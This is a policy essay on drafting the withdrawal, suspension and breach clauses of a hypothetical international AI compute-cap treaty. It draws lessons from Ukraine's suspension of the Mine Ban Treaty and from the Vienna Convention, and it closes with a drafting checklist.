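The legal objections were strong. In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic point out that the convention's bans apply "under any circumstances", that it allows no reservations, and that it provides for withdrawal but not for suspension. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, is slightly more permissive in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He argues that a state that may withdraw may also take the lesser step of suspending, but only on the conditions that apply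 to withdrawal. Ukraine's suspension would then have to wait until the end of the war, as a withdrawal would.

Norway, Switzerland and at least four other governments formally objected. According to *States Parties Affirm*, by the Norwegian aid organisation NPA, the members' annual meeting concluded in December 2025 that the convention does not allow suspension and that Ukraine is still bound by it.

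The ruling seems to have changed little in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) told the members in June that several sources suggested Ukrainian forces were still using mines and that people in Ukraine were making them. It presented these reports as unconfirmed and added that Ukraine had not filed its annual report. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* treats the violations as established and calls them the most serious in the convention's history, though it says Russia uses far more mines. The members had no penalty ready, and few of them probably wanted to punish a country under invasion. Allegations that Ukraine used mines go back to 2022, so the suspension may have been partly an attempt to legalize what Ukraine was already doing.

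Still, the ruling was useful because Ukraine remains responsible for what it does, and the next government that tries this cannot say that the members accepted it.

An AI treaty could rule out suspension in one sentence. That would settle the legal argument in advance, but it would probably not have stopped Russia or Ukraine from suspending. A more useful clause would make any claimed suspension trigger the same responses from the other parties as a notice of withdrawal, such as an emergency meeting and a ban on chip sales. The suspending state would stay bound, and its notice period would start only when it filed a proper notice. If the suspension itself started the period, it would become an easier way of giving notice.

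Refusing to admit inspectors for, say, thirty days should have the same consequences, since Russia blocked inspections for half a year before it announced anything. But governments have to carry out this remedy, and they may hesitate when they sympathise with the offender or depend on it.

### Claiming a breach

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A secret training run well above the compute cap would surely qualify. What the other parties may then do depends on how the breach affects them:

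- By unanimous agreement, they can suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only in their relations with the offender.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party can suspend its own duties if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others.

A limit on AI training fits the last description well, since one large secret run could put every other member at a disadvantage. A single proven violation could release every member from the cap within about three months, the usual minimum wait under Article 65, or sooner if they claimed special urgency. This is fair to states that have complied, but it also gives any state that wants to leave the treaty a motive to accuse another member. The accusation can be weak, as Russia's complaint about American sanctions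 shows.

A treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60. Drafters could therefore require a government that alleges a breach to give its evidence to the treaty's inspectors and wait thirty days for a finding before it suspends any part of the treaty. But a government whose evidence came from spies might refuse to share it, and the inspectors might not be able to reach a conclusion in thirty days.

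The drafters should also settle what a suspending party may do. Article 72 bars it from acts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's return to operation. Training a new frontier model is arguably such an act, because the model will still exist when the suspension ends. The text could allow an innocent party to prepare for a large training run but not start one until the inspectors confirm the breach. That would keep a false accusation from doing permanent damage, but if the breach is real, honest members would stay behind the cheater for a few more weeks.

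### An outsider's breakthrough

An outsider cannot breach a treaty it never joined, as Kolb notes of Russia and the mine convention. A member alarmed by an outsider's progress would therefore have to rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent to the treaty. A state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach.

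Suppose someone outside the treaty trains a model far ahead of any other, using a hundredth of the computation that experts thought necessary. A member could argue that the compute cap rested on the assumption that dangerous models need huge clusters, which inspectors can find, and that nobody foresaw the discovery that proved this assumption wrong.

It might well satisfy the test of essential basis, particularly if it had said when it joined that it was relying on that belief. Ukraine similarly argued that it had joined the mine convention relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States undertook not to use force against it.

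It is harder to decide whether the change was unforeseen. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic reply to Ukraine that it could have foreseen a war of some kind. Kolb thinks this is the wrong test, because Article 62 excludes only changes that the parties actually foresaw, and somebody has to prove that they did. On Kolb's reading, a breakthrough in method is more likely to count as unforeseen than the gradual catching-up that Finke has in mind, which every negotiator would have discussed.

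The member would probably fail the last test. The breakthrough has made keeping its training runs under the cap much more dangerous, but its duty to do so is the same as before.

Courts have been strict about this. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. In the best-known attempt, Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice in May 1992 that it was ending their 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited changed circumstances, and also breach, because Czechoslovakia was building works that would divert the river. The International Court of Justice rejected both claims in 1997. It held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992, so Hungary's notice came too early.

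Under the reasoning in the Danube case, a member that saw a rival equip an enormous data centre could not claim a breach of an AI treaty until the prohibited training began, unless the treaty also limited data centres.

Even a firm rule against such claims takes a long time to apply. The court took five years to rule on Hungary's notice, and a state that invoked Article 62 in bad faith would have finished its training run long before any judgment. Drafters can weaken the claim by writing into the treaty that the parties foresaw sudden advances by outsiders, including much cheaper training methods. They would then need to offer a worried member an alternative, such as an emergency conference that could raise the cap for everyone within a few weeks. The Washington Naval Treaty similarly let a party call a conference if its security had changed. If the conference deadlocked, the member might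 still leave unlawfully.

### Secret violation

Open withdrawal is fairly unusual. Helfer reports that of 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, only 191 had lost a member through withdrawal. A state that cheats instead gives no notice. Finke mentions that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. That convention has no inspectors, so its three-month notice period gave the other members no protection.

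A longer notice period makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a state cares only about how soon it can have a forbidden model. If it cheats and nobody notices, it saves the whole notice period. If the others catch it, their response sets it back by some number of months compared with leaving lawfully. Cheating then pays whenever:

chance of detection < notice period ÷ (notice period + setback)

With a setback of two years, inspectors need a 14 percent chance of catching the state if the notice period is four months, 33 percent if it is twelve months, and 50 percent if it is two years. These percentages are only illustrative, because real governments also care about their reputation and alliances. But before tripling the notice period, a drafter should check whether inspectors can achieve the higher chance of detection it would require.

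They also have to be quick, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days, so monthly visits could miss the whole run. Instruments that monitor the chips continuously would be much more likely to detect it, but only at sites the inspectors know about.

### Starting the clock and watching until the last day

The notice period should start on a date that nobody can dispute, and the simplest choice is the day the depositary receives written notice. The treaty should require the depositary to inform every party within two days. The depositary took three days to do this for Ukraine's notice. A state that revokes its notice should have to serve the full period if it gives notice again, and no exit should take effect early for any reason.

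The treaty could also require a notice to include a declaration of the state's chips, data centres and stored models. The middle estimate of response time allows two months for verifying these, and a declaration would give the inspectors a head start. The notice period would not begin if the declaration was incomplete. This could cause disputes over completeness, so the inspectors should have perhaps two weeks to reject a declaration, after which it would stand.

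Inspections matter most during the notice period, when a state has already shown that it wants to do what the treaty forbids. The treaty could automatically increase inspections from the day of notice and pause the notice period whenever the state blocks them. A state that gave twelve months' notice and blocked inspections for 60 days would then leave after fourteen months. A withdrawing state should also lose its vote on inspections of its own territory, which would fix the weakness in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A state could still expel the inspectors, but it could not then claim to have left lawfully, and the other states would not need to debate whether something had gone wrong.

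Preparation during the notice period is harder to deal with. A freeze on new chips and large building projects from the day of notice would help, but a government that knew about it would buy first and give notice afterwards. Drafters could measure the freeze from the state's holdings a year before the notice and make the state switch off anything added since. That would also hurt companies that had expanded for ordinary commercial reasons, so the rule should probably cover only the largest sites. Permanent limits on chips avoid the timing problem, as the mine convention's ban on stockpiling did, but they burden members far more. Requiring a state to dismantle its clusters before it leaves is stricter still and would deter some states from joining.

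### Delaying exit during a war

Under the mine convention and the nuclear ban treaty, a state that is at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. This makes sense for weapons that governments are most tempted to use in wartime, and there is a case for doing the same in an AI treaty. A state at war has a strong motive to race for better AI, and its rivals may be too busy to respond.

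But because the rule depends on whether a state is at war when the notice period ends, it gives a state that fears war a reason to leave early, while it is still at peace. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine when they left the mine convention (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). They could leave because nobody had attacked them. A longer notice period would make such states leave even earlier, since a war would have more time to break out before their withdrawal took effect.

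The rule also stops the victim of an attack from withdrawing, not just the aggressor. Ukraine, which could not lawfully leave, announced an unlawful exit. Kolb wonders whether other states will now hesitate to join such treaties, for fear of fighting an enemy that is not bound.

In an AI treaty, the rule would most affect the great powers, whose membership matters most, because they are often involved in some armed conflict. If an American notice period had ended during the fighting with Iran in 2026, the withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting stopped, even though that war had nothing to do with AI. The United States would be unlikely to sign on those terms. A short extension with a fixed maximum, perhaps three months, would be easier to accept and would still give the other parties extra time, so it seems better to leave the open-ended version out.

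### A notice period that changes

Any fixed notice period will go out of date as construction speeds up and training methods improve. A technical body could revise the period every year or two using current measurements, as long as the treaty specifies what the period is for.

This instruction is hard to write because the same measurement can support both a shorter notice period and a longer one. Suppose the fastest construction time for a large data centre, on which Finke bases the four-month period, fell to two months. By the same reasoning, the notice period should also fall to two months, because members would have to leave sooner to stay ahead of an outsider. But a departing member could also build faster, so the remaining parties would want more notice from it. Governments should decide in the treaty which of these dangers worries them more, because engineers can't settle that by measuring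 construction time.

The notice period could instead depend on how much computing capacity the departing state has, so that a state with few chips could leave sooner. The table assumes that the other parties need twelve months in total. The notice period is those twelve months minus the time a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take, with no other delays counted.

| Capacity in H100s | Time for the run | Notice needed |
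|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | None |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 11½ months |
| 1.1 million | 26 hours | 12 months |

Going from 10,000 chips to 1.1 million adds only four months to the notice required, because a large cluster trains so quickly that nearly all the protection has to come from notice. A detailed scale would therefore achieve little, and two notice periods would be enough, a short one for states with only a few thousand chips and the full one for everyone else. The treaty would have to base the period on a state's highest capacity over the past year and stop the state from buying more chips during the notice period. Even then, a state close to the threshold would have a reason to hide some chips.

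Governments can fairly object that they want to know their exit terms when they join. A right to leave works as insurance only if a state can count on it, and a parliament that approved a treaty with six months' notice would be angry to find that a committee had raised it to twelve. An increase could also prompt the withdrawals it was meant to slow. If the body announced in October that the period would double in January, a hesitant member would have a strong reason to give notice in December.

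The treaty could reduce the problem by setting minimum and maximum notice periods, for instance six and twelve months, and by applying the period in force on the day of notice. A government could then judge the worst case before signing. States would still have an incentive to leave just before an increase, but the amount they could gain would be limited.

On balance, the two-step version is worth considering, but frequent revision is probably not worth the trouble. A technical body can instead revise the compute cap and chip limits, as the draft by Scher and colleagues already lets it do with training limits. Members would expect the cap and chip limits to change, and tighter chip limits lengthen the resumption time without changing anyone's right to leave.

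### A checklist for a draft clause

1. Does the notice period start on a single date that every party can check, and does a new notice always mean a full new wait?
2. Must the departing state declare its chips, data centres and stored models when it gives notice?
3. Do inspections continue until the last day, and does the clock stop if the state blocks them?
4. What may the state build, buy or connect while it waits? Any work it can finish during the notice period will not delay it afterwards.
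5. Does an announced suspension, or a refusal to admit inspectors, set off the same response as a formal notice?
6. Who decides whether a party has committed a material breach, and what may the others do before the decision?
7. Does the treaty record that the parties foresaw a breakthrough by an outsider, and does it give a worried member a quick alternative to leaving?
8. Could inspectors catch a secret training run before it finished? If not, a longer notice period may mainly encourage cheating.
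9. Can a state at war ever leave?
10. If the length can change, does the treaty fix a minimum and a maximum?
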